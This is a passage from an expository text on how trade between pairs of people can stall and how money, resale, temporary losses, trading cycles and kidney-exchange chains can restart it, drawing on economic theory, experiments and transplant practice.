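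Deride and colleagues criticise this approach because the best direction depends on the units of measurement. If traders count flour in grams instead of kilograms, each unit of flour is worth less, so the best direction contains relatively less flour. The criticism is weaker if traders need only achieve a fraction of the highest rate, because a change of units would then change the fraction but not the result.

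In the model of Deride and colleagues, people buy and sell one good at a time. A trader's threshold price for a good is its marginal utility divided by the marginal utility of money. Traders sell only at or above their threshold plus a premium, and buy only at or below their threshold minus a premium. If a seller's threshold is 1, a buyer's is 2 and both want a premium of 0.4, the seller accepts 1.4 or more and the buyer pays up to 1.6, so they can trade. With premiums of 0.6, they can't. Once they agree on a price, they trade until one of them no longer wants to trade more at that price.

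The premiums keep the trades from becoming too small. Deride and colleagues show that a trade with a premium of δ raises each person's utility by at least μδ², where μ is a positive constant for the whole economy. Since utilities are bounded, trade must stop after finitely many deals. Everyone then lowers their premiums and trade starts again. Halving the premiums allows up to four times as many deals before the next stop. As the premiums approach zero, the holdings and threshold prices converge to an equilibrium in which everyone agrees on the price of every good.

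Deride and colleagues also show that people don't need to trade bundles of goods. As long as everyone keeps some money, supporting prices exist once nobody can gain by buying or selling a single good for money. The convergence proof requires that everyone always keeps some of every good, though they expect that a weaker condition would do, and either condition rules out the stall by assumption.

With indivisible goods, trade may reach an efficient outcome even if premiums don't disappear completely. *Decentralized Dynamics in Trading Networks* (2026) studies bilateral contracts that people either sign in full or not at all. The signed contracts are efficient if the total gap between the parties' offers is small compared with the smallest possible gain from a better set of contracts.

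Prices can also settle in a market where people know very little. *Walrasian non-tâtonnement* (2026) simulates a livestock market in which buyers start with low offers for a sheep and gradually raise them, while sellers start with high ones and gradually lower them. In one run, the equilibrium price was 3,253 Moroccan dirhams. The average price was 315 dirhams below this in the first third of the trades, 112 below it in the second and 54 below it in the last. The sellers who traded early had lower costs and sold for less, so some of them received less than the equilibrium price. In a market with one good and money, a sale needs only a buyer and a seller, so the problem of pairwise trade stalling does not arise.

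Trade can still stall in some recent models. In *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025), each person proposes prices and trades to others, and two people trade only if their proposals are compatible. The process can stop at an inefficient allocation, and some efficient allocations cannot be reached from the initial holdings. The paper treats this failure of coordination as intrinsic to trade between pairs. Whether prices and holdings always converge in this model is still an open question.

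## Restarting stalled trade with money, resale or temporary losses

When no pair can gain by trading goods for their own use, two-party deals can still carry out a three-way exchange if someone accepts a good to pass it on. Economists call this indirect exchange. But the person in the middle has to take something they don't want and rely on trading it away later.

### Scarf's economy

In 1959 Herbert Scarf published an example of an economy in which Walras's price-adjustment procedure never converges. Ghosal and Porter adapt the example to trade between pairs. Each of three traders owns one unit of one good and needs two goods in equal amounts.

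| Trader | Owns | Utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit of good 1 | min(x₁, x₂) |
| 2 | 1 unit of good 2 | min(x₂, x₃) |
| 3 | 1 unit of good 3 | min(x₁, x₃) |

All three traders start with a utility of 0. Traders 1 and 2 together hold goods 1 and 2, the two goods trader 1 needs, but trader 2 can't gain anything without good 3. Each of the other pairs can also help only one of its members, so nobody trades if both sides of a deal must gain.

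But suppose trader 2 gives trader 1 half a unit of good 2 for half a unit of good 1. Trader 1's utility rises to 1/2, and trader 2's stays at 0. Trader 2 then gives the half unit of good 1 to trader 3 for half a unit of good 3, and both their utilities rise to 1/2. This outcome is efficient because each unit of utility requires two units of goods, and there are only three units in total.

Trader 2 never loses anything, so the stall depends entirely on requiring both sides to gain strictly, and the starting allocation isn't pairwise optimal. The convergence argument for final deals doesn't apply here because it assumes that everyone prefers more of every good, while trader 2 has no use for good 1. If all the traders valued every good even slightly, trader 1 could offer 0.5 units of good 1 for 0.4 units of good 2, and both would gain. The stall of Fay, Gus and Hal is much more robust, since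 it persists even if each trader values their third good half as much as their second-best one.

*Out-of-Equilibrium Dynamics with Decentralized Exchange* (Ghosal and Porter, 2010) describes an earlier version of the model, which requires only that the person who receives an offer is no worse off. That rule by itself would let trader 2 accept the first deal.

### Trading at a loss

Ghosal and Porter's remedy is to let traders make mistakes or experiment. In each period, a trader has some probability of proposing or accepting a deal that lowers their utility, up to a limit. Both the probability and the limit shrink to zero over time. The earlier version compares this to simulated annealing, a method that searches for the best solution to a problem by sometimes moving to a worse one, but less and less often.

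In simulations of Scarf's economy, total utility stayed at 0 without experimentation and rose with it. With more experimentation, utility rose faster at first but then levelled off slightly lower and fluctuated more. A little experimentation made hardly any difference in economies where trade between pairs was already enough because people had logarithmic utilities and some of every good.

Ghosal and Porter also prove that the process converges to pairwise optimal allocations if everyone's losses add up to a finite total. If we add a trader's past losses back to their current utility, the sum never falls, and it can't grow without limit. So it converges, and utility does too. The losses have to shrink quickly enough to keep their total finite. One of the paper's examples permits a loss of 1/t in period t, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. A limit of 1/t² would guarantee a finite total,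 since those terms add up to about 1.64.

This theorem doesn't help Fay, Gus and Hal, because they stall at an allocation that is already pairwise optimal. Ghosal and Porter prove convergence to efficiency only under assumptions that make trade between pairs enough to reach it without anyone taking a loss. Scarf's economy doesn't satisfy those assumptions, so the evidence that experimentation works there comes from the simulations.

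Losses can help Fay, Gus and Hal, though. Suppose Fay gives Gus 0.1 units of good 2 for 0.1 units of good 3, which is useless to her. Her utility falls by 0.1 and his rises by 0.1. She then gives the good 3 to Hal for 0.1 units of good 1, which raises her utility by 0.2 and his by 0.1. After ten rounds, they have completed the three-way exchange.

Smaller steps reduce each loss but not the total. If Fay is always the one in the middle, her temporary losses add up to 1 by the end of the exchange. If she tolerated losses of only 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025 and so on, their total could never exceed 0.2, and the exchange would stop a fifth of the way through. Trade can therefore stall again under a rule that makes losses shrink toward zero.

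A loss may also become permanent. Suppose Fay gives Gus her whole unit of good 2 for his unit of good 3, but meets Gus again before she meets Hal. She might sell the good 3 back to him for 0.4 units of good 2. Both gain from this second deal, but Fay's utility is now 2.4, down from her original 3, while Gus's is 4.2. The three traders are stalled again, because each holds the same two kinds of goods as at the start.

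### Buying in order to resell

If Fay knew that Hal wanted good 3 and would soon be available, she would have less reason to worry and could treat the first deal as an investment. The same plan works in a larger circle of traders, where each person holds their own favourite good and the next person's. Trader 1 swaps with trader 2, takes the good received to trader 3, and continues around the circle until trader n hands over trader 1's favourite good. With one unit changing hands in each deal, trader 1 gives up something worth 1 in the first deal, receives goods that are worthless to trader 1 in between, and gets something worth 2 in the last.

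Suppose each deal after the first has a 90% chance of success, and a failure leaves trader 1 with a worthless good. With three traders, only one more deal has to succeed, so the expected gain is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. With ten traders, eight more deals have to succeed. The chance of that is about 43%, so trader 1 loses about 0.14 on average. At these odds, the plan is worthwhile in circles of up to eight traders.

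### Jevons's double coincidence of wants

In 1875 the economist William Stanley Jevons identified the first difficulty of barter as finding two people who each have what the other wants. He called this a double coincidence. Starr (1972), in *The Structure of Exchange in Barter and Monetary Economies*, makes the idea precise by taking equilibrium prices as given and asking for trades that meet three conditions:

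1. In every deal, the two sides exchange goods of equal value.
2. Nobody accepts a good they don't want to end up with, or more of it than they want, and nobody gives up a good they don't want to sell.
3. Everyone ends up with everything they planned to buy.

Starr proves that any two of these conditions can always be met together. If people drop the second, they can all trade with one person who acts as a clearing house. If they drop the first, each good can go straight to someone who wants it, but the supplier gets nothing in return from that person and has to trust that others will deliver later. If they drop the third, they can meet the other two by not trading. But all three cannot generally hold at once. They conflict, for example, when each of three people has a good that only the next one wants.

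Money resolves the conflict because people accept it even though they don't want to keep it. Starr exempts money from the second condition and shows that all three can then hold. But he admits this is a sleight of hand, because it doesn't explain why only one good should be exempt. If everyone knows all the prices and trading costs nothing, any good could circulate in the same way.

### What a coordinator can do in one round

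Ostroy and Starr compare money with central coordination in their model, where every pair meets exactly once and exchanges goods of equal value at known equilibrium prices. There is no credit, and the equal-value requirement stops people from taking goods worth more than those they give up.

To see how a coordinator can succeed, suppose four traders form a ring. Each has a sack of goods that the next one wants, and all the sacks have the same value.

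1. Traders 1 and 2 meet and swap sacks, and so do traders 3 and 4. Now 2 and 4 have what they want, while 1 has the sack meant for 3, and 3 has the sack meant for 1.
2. Traders 1 and 4 meet, and so do 2 and 3. They don't trade.
3. Traders 1 and 3 meet and swap. Traders 2 and 4 also meet, but have nothing left to do.

A swap between any two members splits a ring into two smaller ones. A smaller ring may contain only one person, who already has what they want. The coordinator has the members of each ring swap at their first opportunity, so everyone who still needs to trade has yet to meet the others in their smaller ring. More complicated plans are sums of rings, and the coordinator adds up the trades each ring requires.

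Without a coordinator, two people may be unable to tell whether they should swap. The following example is smaller than the one in Ostroy and Starr's proof. Five people meet in this order:

| Day | Meetings |
|---|---|
| Monday | Amy and Ben, Dan and Eve |
| Tuesday | Amy and Cleo, Ben and Dan |
| Wednesday | Amy and Dan, Cleo and Eve |
| Thursday | Amy and Eve, Ben and Cleo |
| Friday | Ben and Eve, Cleo and Dan |

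They might be in either of two economies. Everyone who has anything has one sack of it, and all sacks are worth the same.

| Person | First economy | Second economy |
|---|---|---|
| Amy | has salt, wants rope | has salt, wants rope |
| Ben | has nothing | has salt, wants wool |
| Cleo | has wool, wants salt | has wool, wants salt |
| Dan | has nothing | has rope, wants salt |
| Eve | has rope, wants wool | has nothing |

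On Tuesday, Cleo offers Amy wool for salt. In the first economy, Amy has to accept for the salt to reach Cleo, because Eve will already have met Cleo when she meets Amy on Thursday. If Amy accepts, she can exchange the wool for Eve's rope.

In the second economy Amy has to refuse the wool. If she took it, she couldn't get it to Ben, because their meeting was on Monday. Dan couldn't take it to him either, because he meets Ben on Tuesday, before he could get the wool from Amy. If she refuses, she can swap salt for rope with Dan on Wednesday, and Ben and Cleo can swap salt for wool on Thursday.

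But on Tuesday Amy and Cleo have the same goods, wants and trading history in both economies, so any rule they follow fails in one of the two. Amy could tell the economies apart if she remembered what Ben wanted on Monday, but the decentralised rules in this theorem let people remember only their own goods, wants and trades. Ostroy and Starr argue that people would have too many records to keep if they also had to track the histories of their partners, their partners' partners and so on.

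### How much money is enough

Now suppose each of the five people also has silver worth one sack. In either economy, they can follow the simple rule of buying what they want from anyone selling it and paying in silver.

In the first economy, Cleo buys Amy's salt on Tuesday and sells her wool to Eve on Wednesday, and Amy buys Eve's rope on Thursday. In the second, Cleo buys Amy's salt and Dan buys Ben's on Tuesday. Amy buys Dan's rope on Wednesday, and Ben buys Cleo's wool on Thursday. Everyone ends up with the goods they wanted and as much silver as they started with.

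Ostroy and Starr prove that this kind of rule always works in one round if each person holds enough money to pay for all their planned purchases of other goods. People may need that much because they can meet all their sellers before meeting any buyers. The condition is often stricter than necessary. Amy, for instance, needed no silver at the start in either economy, because she sold her salt before she bought rope. Ostroy and Starr suggest that people could get by with less money if they could choose to sell first.

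A trader with large stocks of every good could replace money by buying everything others want to sell and supplying everything they want to buy. To finish in one round, the trader needs enough of each good to cover everyone else's purchases. People also have to know who the trader is. Under the money rule, two people need to know only which good is money and what each of them wants and can supply.

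The money doesn't have to be useful in itself. Ostroy and Starr describe it as a counting device that makes sure people pay for what they take, and note that it doesn't need to be a tangible good. So a reliable shared record of payments could do the same job. If people also like to consume the money, or can spend it on something else, they may run out of it too early, as Fay, Gus and Hal did when they bought luxuries from the pedlar.

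### Letting every good serve as money

Starr (1976), in *Decentralized Nonmonetary Trade*, examines what happens if people accept any good as payment. When two people meet, each sells the other whatever they have for sale that the other wants. If one still owes the other, the debtor pays with any other goods they have for sale. This rule is as simple as the money rule, and nobody has to know which good is money.

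In the second economy above, the rule leads Amy to take Cleo's wool and Ben to take Dan's rope on Tuesday. Cleo and Dan now have the salt they wanted. Amy has the wool that Ben wants and Ben has the rope that Amy wants, but they don't meet again that week. If the meetings repeat in the same order, Amy and Ben can swap the following Monday.

Only half of the four planned purchases took place in the first round, which is the worst case. Starr proves that the value of unmet demand falls by at least half in every round. Everything for sale at the start of a round changes hands at least once, because its owner either meets someone who wants it or has already used it to settle a debt. Each payment in an unwanted good is matched by a delivery of equal value that somebody wanted, so at least half of all deliveries, by value, satisfy demand.

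After ten rounds, less than 0.1% of the original demand can remain. But with 1,000 traders, a round takes 999 periods, so ten rounds take 9,990. With enough money, the traders would complete all their trades in 999 periods. Starr could not prove that the barter rule always finishes in a finite time, but he found no example in which it goes on forever.

The rule also requires people to accept goods on the assumption that they can resell them at known prices. That assumption is more plausible in a model that starts with equilibrium prices than in a market where people are still trying to discover them.

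### Which good becomes money

In *A Walrasian Theory of Money and Barter*, Banerjee and Maskin (1996) question whether long chains of exchange are the real problem with barter. If every good has a well-known marketplace, a banana seller who is paid in apples can trade them at the apple market. The whole chain may be long, but each person makes only a few trades. They think a seller who refuses apples is more likely to do so because she can't judge their quality and expects the buyer to give her bad ones.

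Their model has the same circle of wants as the opening example, in which growers want bread, bakers want cheese and dairymen want apples. Each good comes in a high and a low quality. A high-quality unit takes twice the labour to make but is worth more than twice as much to its consumers, so making low-quality goods is wasteful. Only those who make or consume a good can tell the two qualities apart.

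Bakers don't eat apples, so they assume that any apples offered to them are low-quality. Growers therefore pay for bread with low-quality apples, which bakers then use to buy cheese. In general, only a low-quality good can serve as money. It is the good whose two qualities differ least in value to consumers, because making its low-quality version wastes the least.

Suppose the good used as money is apples, and dairymen value a good apple 4.5 times as much as a bad one. With five trading periods, Banerjee and Maskin's formulas imply that growers spend 60% of their labour on bad apples. For each unit of labour, they produce 0.2 good apples and 0.6 bad ones, which the dairymen value as much as 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.6 = 1.5 bad apples. If growers grew only good apples, they would produce 0.5 of them, worth 2.25 bad apples. Using apples as money therefore reduces the value of the crop by a third. The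 loss is smaller if the same apples can change hands more often.

Money with no use of its own, such as paper money, avoids this waste because it costs almost nothing to make. But if its value falls too quickly, traders go back to using apples. The model also fits some of the history of gold. Archimedes' density test made it harder to pass off bad metal as good, and serrated edges made it harder to pass off clipped coins as whole.

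*Endogenous Currency Formation in An Online Environment* uses records from a message board where players of the video game Diablo II arranged trades. A currency emerged from barter there, and the study concludes that the difficulty of making exchanges mattered more than a lack of knowledge about the goods.

### What people do in experiments

Laboratory experiments on indirect exchange often use a model that Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright published in 1989. Each person produces one good, wants to consume another, and meets others in random pairs. In EconPort's *Kiyotaki Wright Hazlett Experiment*, a classroom version with three types of people and three goods, a pair can trade only if at least one of them accepts a good they don't consume. The good with the lowest storage cost becomes money. Economics Network describes a similar exercise in which students start using a consumption good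 as a medium of exchange without being told to.

However, people don't always accept the right goods. Ochs and Duffy (1999), in *Emergence of Money as a Medium of Exchange*, tested whether people learn to use the goods that the theory predicts. Their subjects tended to follow fundamental strategies, accepting an unwanted good only if it was cheaper to store than the one they gave up. They did so even when they could have earned more from speculative strategies, in which a person accepts a good that costs more to store because it is easier to trade later. They seemed to rely mainly on which choices had paid off in the past. Fay would have to make a similar speculative choice to accept good 3 from Gus.

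Porter's 2012 thesis, *Out-of-equilibrium economic dynamics and persistent polarisation*, extends the model of random offers to networks in which simulated traders can learn to accept a worthless but widely available good as money.

Other experiments gave people tokens with no value of their own, which help only if people have a reason to accept them. If everyone knows which trade will be the last, nobody should accept a token in that trade, so nobody should accept one in the trade before it, and so on back to the start. Jiang, Norman and colleagues, in *Is Money Essential?*, use games of limited length, some designed so that accepting money can still be worthwhile if others accept it too. Money substantially raised output and welfare in those games, but not in games where accepting it could not be worthwhile in equilibrium.

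Money can even hinder trade when people can swap goods directly. Hey and Di Cagno (2016), in *Does Money Impede Convergence?*, ran 24 sessions with ten people each. Five people started each trading day with one good and five with another. Someone who ended the day with x units of the first good and y of the second earned 10√(xy) euro cents. If everyone started with 40 units, a person who didn't trade earned nothing, while one who swapped half their goods at the equilibrium price earned €2.

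People could exchange the two goods directly in half of the sessions and had to use tokens for every trade in the other half. The market for the first good was open in the morning and the market for the second in the afternoon, so people who started with the first good sold before they bought, and the rest bought before they sold. The tokens became worthless at the end of the session, so the researchers kept the end uncertain. Each session lasted at least 18 days, then had a 50% chance of ending after each day.

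Hey and Di Cagno also compared two ways of organising the market. In one, people could make and accept offers throughout the trading period, and in the other, they each submitted an offer and a computer found a price that cleared the market. In both, when people had to use money, prices approached equilibrium more slowly and people achieved less of the possible gains from trade. But money only added a step in this experiment because each person had what the others wanted and could have swapped directly, which people in a three-way stall can't do.

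## Exchanging indivisible things in cycles

Trade in whole houses can stall in the same way as trade in divisible goods. Suppose owners 1, 2 and 3 have houses A, B and C. Each needs only one house, and they rank the houses as follows:

| Owner | House owned | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, A, C |
| 2 | B | C, B, A |
| 3 | C | A, C, B |

No two of them will swap. Owner 1 wants B, but owner 2 likes A least. Owner 2 wants C, but owner 3 likes B least. Owner 3 wants A, but owner 1 likes C least. If all three trade together, though, each gets their first choice.

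Unlike traders with divisible goods, house owners can't adjust the amounts they exchange, so a ring is an improvement only if each member likes the house they get at least as much as the one they give up, and at least one member likes their new house more. To find such a ring, we only need to know how each person ranks the houses.

### Top trading cycles

In 1974 Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf studied a market like this with any number of owners. Each owner has one house, ranks all the houses without ties, and can't pay or receive money. Anderson, Ashlagi and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Dynamic Barter Exchange*, credit them with describing the top trading cycles algorithm, which finds an allocation in the core. It works like this:

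1. Everyone points to the owner of their favourite house among those still in the market. People who like their own house best point to themselves.
2. Starting from any owner, follow the pointing from person to person. The number of owners is finite, so the path must eventually return to someone it has already passed. There is therefore always at least one ring.
3. Everyone in a ring takes the house they are pointing to and leaves the market.
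4. The remaining owners start again from step 1.

Suppose two more owners join the first three. The table lists only the houses that each owner likes at least as much as their own.

| Owner | House owned | Acceptable houses, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D, B, A |
| 2 | B | C, B |
| 3 | C | E, A, C |
| 4 | D | E, A, D |
| 5 | E | D, B, E |

In the first round, owner 1 points to 4, 2 to 3, 3 to 5, 4 to 5, and 5 to 4. Owners 4 and 5 form the only ring, so they swap and leave. In the second round, owner 1 points to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, so they make the same three-way exchange as before. Owners 1 and 3 don't get their first choices, but everyone is better off than at the start.

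The result is always efficient. Those who leave in the first round have their favourite houses, so any other house would make them worse off. Those who leave in the second round have their favourites among the houses that were left, so they could do better only by taking a house from someone in the first group. The same reasoning applies to every later round.

The algorithm's allocation is also in the core. Suppose a coalition could redistribute its members' original houses so that some gained and none lost. Let Xena be the first of the gainers to leave the market. The house she would gain left in an earlier round, so its original owner left then too and is not one of the gainers. He must therefore get the same house from the coalition as from the algorithm. The coalition can give him that house only if its original owner is also a member, and the same is true of everyone else in his ring.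 So the whole ring belongs to the coalition, and its members need all their houses for themselves. The coalition therefore cannot give Xena the house she would gain.

Supporting prices also exist, even though houses are indivisible. Suppose that in the example D and E cost 2 and the other houses cost 1. If each owner sells their house and buys the best one they can afford, each gets the house that the algorithm gives them. In general, setting higher prices for houses that leave earlier is enough to support the algorithm's allocation.

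### What a limit on length does

These guarantees depend on allowing rings of any length. If only two people can trade at a time, owners 4 and 5 still swap, but the other three can't make a mutually beneficial swap. The earlier bound, that an improving ring needs no more members than there are goods, doesn't rule out any ring here, because there are as many houses as owners. If everyone's favourite house belongs to the next person in a circle and their own house is their second choice, nobody can gain unless the whole circle trades.

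Limiting trade to pairs can also leave the market without a stable outcome. Suppose owner 1 ranks the first three houses B, C, A, owner 2 ranks them C, A, B, and owner 3 ranks them A, B, C. Any two owners would gain by swapping. But if owners 1 and 2 swap, owner 2 gets only a second choice. Owner 2 would rather cancel the deal and swap with owner 3, who would also gain. Owner 3 would then rather swap with owner 1, and owner 1 with owner 2. If people can cancel their contracts and only pairs can trade, someone always has a reason to switch. The three-way exchange would end this by giving everyone their first choice.

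Final deals between pairs can also give everyone their first choice in this case. Owner 2 first swaps with owner 1 to get A, then exchanges A for C with owner 3. But this requires owner 2 to pass on a house received from someone else, and not everything that people exchange can be passed on.

### People who own several things

If people own several objects, they may need to trade bundles. Beynier, Bouveret and colleagues (2019) study this case in *Efficiency, Sequenceability and Deal-Optimality in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, assuming that a bundle's value is the sum of its objects' values. They define a cycle deal as a ring in which each person passes some objects to the next. In the simplest kind, each person passes one object. An allocation can meet a series of increasingly strict conditions. The first is that no such deal between two people would benefit both, the next is that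 no such deal among up to three people would benefit everyone involved, and so on up to all n people.

The strictest of these conditions is that no ring of people, whatever its length, could make all its members better off by passing on one object each. Beynier and colleagues prove that an allocation meets this condition exactly when it could result from a picking sequence, in which people take turns to choose their favourite remaining object. The turns can come in any order, and some people may have more turns than others.

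The proof resembles the argument for top trading cycles. We can reconstruct the sequence by finding someone who holds their favourite among all the objects, letting them pick it first, and repeating with what remains. If nobody holds their favourite remaining object, each person points to whoever holds it. Some of these people must form a cycle, and everyone in it would gain by trading. This gives a fast test, with a running time that grows at most in proportion to nm² for n people and m objects.

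Every efficient allocation passes the test, but some inefficient ones do too. Suppose one person values three objects at 5, 4 and 2, and another values them at 8, 2 and 1. If the first person picks the first object and the second person then takes the other two, their utilities are 5 and 3. No one-for-one swap helps both. But if the first person trades the first object for the other two, their utilities rise to 6 and 8.

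An improvement can require a deal that involves every person and every object. In a four-person version of an example by Beynier and colleagues, person 1 has a lamp, person 2 a clock, person 3 a desk and person 4 three chairs. Person 4 values the desk at 2 and each chair at 1/3. Person 3 will give up the desk only for the clock, person 2 will give up the clock only for the lamp, and person 1 will give up the lamp only for all three chairs. Person 4 can get the desk without making anyone worse off only if all four people trade and all six objects change hands.

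Sometimes even a single ring is not enough. Beynier and colleagues give an example in which three people have two objects each:

| Person | Holds | Value of object 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 and 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Everyone starts with a utility of 9. In one ring, person 1 gives object 1 to person 2, who gives object 4 to person 3, who gives object 6 to person 1. Persons 1 and 3 gain 1 each, but person 2 loses 1. In another ring, person 1 gives object 2 to person 3, who gives object 5 to person 2, who gives object 3 to person 1. Person 2 gains 1, person 3 loses 1, and person 1 breaks even. Neither ring is acceptable by itself, but together they raise person 1's utility to 10 and leave the others at 9. If the objects were divisible, persons 2 and 3 could both gain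 by trading only with each other. Person 2 could give person 3 object 4 for half of object 5, and then person 2 would gain 0.5 and person 3 would gain 1.

Simple swaps can do more if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the objects can be arranged in a line, such as appointments from morning to evening, so that each person likes an object less the further it is from their favourite on either side. Beynier and colleagues show that if no one-for-one swap then helps both sides, no larger ring of one-for-one trades helps all its members either. If everyone has just one object, the allocation is therefore efficient. The three-house stall cannot occur with single-peaked preferences, because each house in it is somebody's last choice, and nobody with such preferences likes the middle of three objects least.

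### Ideal exchanges and the Coase theorem

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if property rights are clear and bargaining is costless, people will reach an efficient outcome no matter who owns what at the start. Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, tests several versions of this claim for a finite number of indivisible things, assuming that people rank bundles of them without ties.

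If people trade only in pairs, and only when both gain, trade eventually stops. But Lü proves that the final distribution can depend on the initial one. For example, if there is only one object and everyone wants it, whoever starts with it keeps it. He also proves that the final distribution can be inefficient, using an example of three people who have the same preferences over single objects as the three house owners.

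Lü then replaces swaps with "ideal exchanges", in which any number of people move to a new distribution whenever it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Under this rule, trade always ends at an efficient distribution. Each exchange is a Pareto improvement, so no distribution can recur, and because there are finitely many distributions, trade must eventually stop. It can stop only when no improvement remains. As Lü admits, the theorem is almost a tautology, because the rule assumes that people find and carry out every improving deal, including ones as complicated as those above. The theorem also doesn't show which efficient distribution they will reach.

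He argues that money doesn't solve the problem, since one of the three objects could be a $20 note. Its owner wants an object that another person won't sell for $20, so nobody trades. The owner could buy the third object, which is worth less to them than the $20, and exchange it for the one they want, but they would again have to accept a temporary loss.

But a single note is an unusually weak form of money. Suppose the house owners have plenty of cash and value their first choice at 3, their own house at 2 and their last choice at 1. If they value a second house as much as a first, each can buy their favourite for 2.5 and sell their own for 2.5, and every sale benefits both sides. But if they can live in only one house, moving from A to B is worth only 1 to owner 1, while owner 2 wants at least 2 for B. The purchase makes sense only if owner 1 can count on selling A. So even with cash, owners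 who need only one house may have to coordinate.

### Kidney exchange

An organisation can do the searching for kidney exchanges. Many patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose blood or tissue type is unsuitable. Two such pairs can exchange donors if each donor is compatible with the other patient. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2007), in *Efficient Kidney Exchange*, compare this to Jevons's double coincidence of wants, because US law has banned the sale of kidneys since 1984. Nobody can accept an unsuitable kidney to trade later, either.

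If the operations in a cycle took place one after another, a patient's donor could give a kidney and the donor who was supposed to give one in return could then withdraw, leaving the patient with no kidney and no donor to offer. Hospitals therefore usually perform all the operations at the same time, four for a two-way exchange and six for a three-way one. Longer cycles are also more likely to fail. If each planned transplant has an independent 10% chance of falling through, a two-way exchange goes ahead 81% of the time, but a ten-way exchange only 35% of the time.

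Blood compatibility depends on two proteins, A and B. People with type AB have both, and people with type O have neither. A patient can't take a kidney from a donor who has a protein the patient lacks. O donors therefore suit patients of every blood type, but O patients need O donors. Even when the blood types fit, a patient may have antibodies against the donor's tissue.

Roth and colleagues give an example with nine pairs. Writing the patient's blood type first and the donor's second, they are O-A, O-B, A-B, A-B, B-A, A-A, A-A, A-A and B-O. The last four pairs have compatible blood types but incompatible tissue, and there are no tissue problems between members of different pairs. Two-way exchanges can produce at most six transplants. One way is to match an A-B pair with the B-A pair, the O-B pair with the B-O pair, and two of the A-A pairs with each other. If three-way exchanges are possible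 too, there can be eight:

- An A-B pair and the B-A pair exchange donors as before.
- The three A-A pairs form a ring, so none of them is left over.
- The O donor from the B-O pair gives to the O-A pair's patient. That pair's A donor gives to the other A-B pair's patient, whose B donor gives to the patient in the B-O pair.

The last exchange matters most in large pools. O donors are scarce there, because they join only if their tissue is incompatible with their own patient. The O donor in the example helps one other pair in a two-way exchange and two in a three-way exchange.

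Roth and colleagues also simulated 500 pools of 25 incompatible pairs, based on US patient data. On average, two-way exchanges could match 8.86 pairs, two- and three-way exchanges could match 11.27, and exchanges of any size could match 11.99. Allowing three-way exchanges therefore added 77% of the matched pairs that were lost by limiting exchanges to two pairs.

They prove that a large pool doesn't need exchanges among more than four pairs if patients have tissue incompatibilities only with their own donors. In a ring of five pairs, at least two patients share a blood type, so we can cut the ring in two there, just as at a repeated good. One of the pieces may be a single pair that can't use its own donor, so the theorem also assumes that the pool contains enough pairs of certain types for that pair to join another exchange.

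A limit of three makes the best set of exchanges harder to compute. If only two-way exchanges are allowed, the task is to find the largest set of separate pairs in a network, which *Barter Exchange with Bounded Trading Cycles* (2024) identifies as a standard matching problem. Fast methods exist for this and for cycles of unlimited length. With a limit of three, however, *Approximation of barter exchanges with cycle length constraints* (2016) shows that no fast method can guarantee more than 697 of every 698 possible transplants unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

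### Waiting times with cycles and chains

Real pools change as people arrive and leave. In the model of Anderson and colleagues, one person arrives in each period with one item to exchange, and each person wants any other person's item with probability p. People leave once they have traded.

Suppose only two-way exchanges are possible and N people are waiting. A newcomer can swap with a given one of them with probability p², since each has to want the other's item. Every swap removes two people, so half of all newcomers must find a partner on arrival to keep the pool from growing. Then 1 − (1 − p²)ᴺ = 1/2, which gives N ≈ 0.69/p². At p = 0.04, N is about 433, and the average in a simulation was 435. Because one person arrives per period, the average wait is also about 435 periods.

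With three-way exchanges, a newcomer could form a ring with any of about N² ordered pairs of people, and each ring works with probability p³. These exchanges remove three people at a time, so only a third of newcomers need to complete one. By this reasoning, N is about 0.64/p^(3/2), or 80 people at p = 0.04. The simulated average was 85, less than a fifth of the number with two-way exchanges alone. Anderson and colleagues prove that waiting times grow in proportion to 1/p^(3/2) if the organiser makes every exchange as soon as it becomes possible, but the constant 0.64 is a conjecture.

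Chains reduce waiting times further. A chain starts with an altruistic donor who gives a kidney without asking for one in return. The donor paired with the first patient then gives to a second patient, and so on. Every pair receives a kidney before giving one, so the operations don't have to be simultaneous. If a donor withdraws, the chain stops, but no pair has given a kidney without getting one. With chains, the average wait is proportional to 1/p. Anderson and colleagues prove that adding cycles of any length would not improve on this rate of growth.

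These differences matter most for patients who are hard to match. Halving p makes the wait four times as long with two-way exchanges, about 2.8 times as long with three-way exchanges, and twice as long with chains. The model gives everyone the same p, but in real pools some patients match only 1–5% of donors and others match far more.

Anderson and colleagues prove that making each exchange as soon as it is possible is close to optimal with two-way exchanges or chains. With three-way exchanges, waiting to collect people into batches can improve the average wait by at most a constant factor, and acting immediately gave the shortest waits in their simulations.

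### Current practice

By the end of 2004, the 14 transplant centres in New England had carried out only five two-way exchanges, according to Roth and colleagues. *Kidney Paired Donation (KPD) in Brazil* (2026), which describes Brazil's first three-way exchange, reports that by 2021 paired donation accounted for a fifth of living-donor kidney transplants to adults in the United States, and for half of those to patients with many antibodies. *Novel Allocation Strategies Can Boost Kidney Exchange Programs* (2026) describes a general move from two-way exchanges to four-way cycles and chains.

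Programmes still differ in the cycles they allow. *A Comprehensive Review of Strategies to Advance Kidney Exchange Programs* (van de Laar, de Heus and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom permits only two- and three-way cycles, to keep exchanges manageable and reduce failures. The Netherlands allows longer cycles and looks for new matches when a final compatibility test fails. Large American programmes rely on long chains, one of which included 70 patients. Each search matches about 30% of patients in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, compared with about 46% in the United States, although the programmes also differ in other ways. When the review appeared in April 2026, Germany still banned paired exchange but was preparing a law to allow it.

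Distance makes simultaneous operations harder to arrange. *Navigating a Quandary in Kidney Exchange Programs* (2025) describes 22 programmes, 15 of which mainly transport the kidney to the patient's hospital. In some of the others, the donor travels instead.

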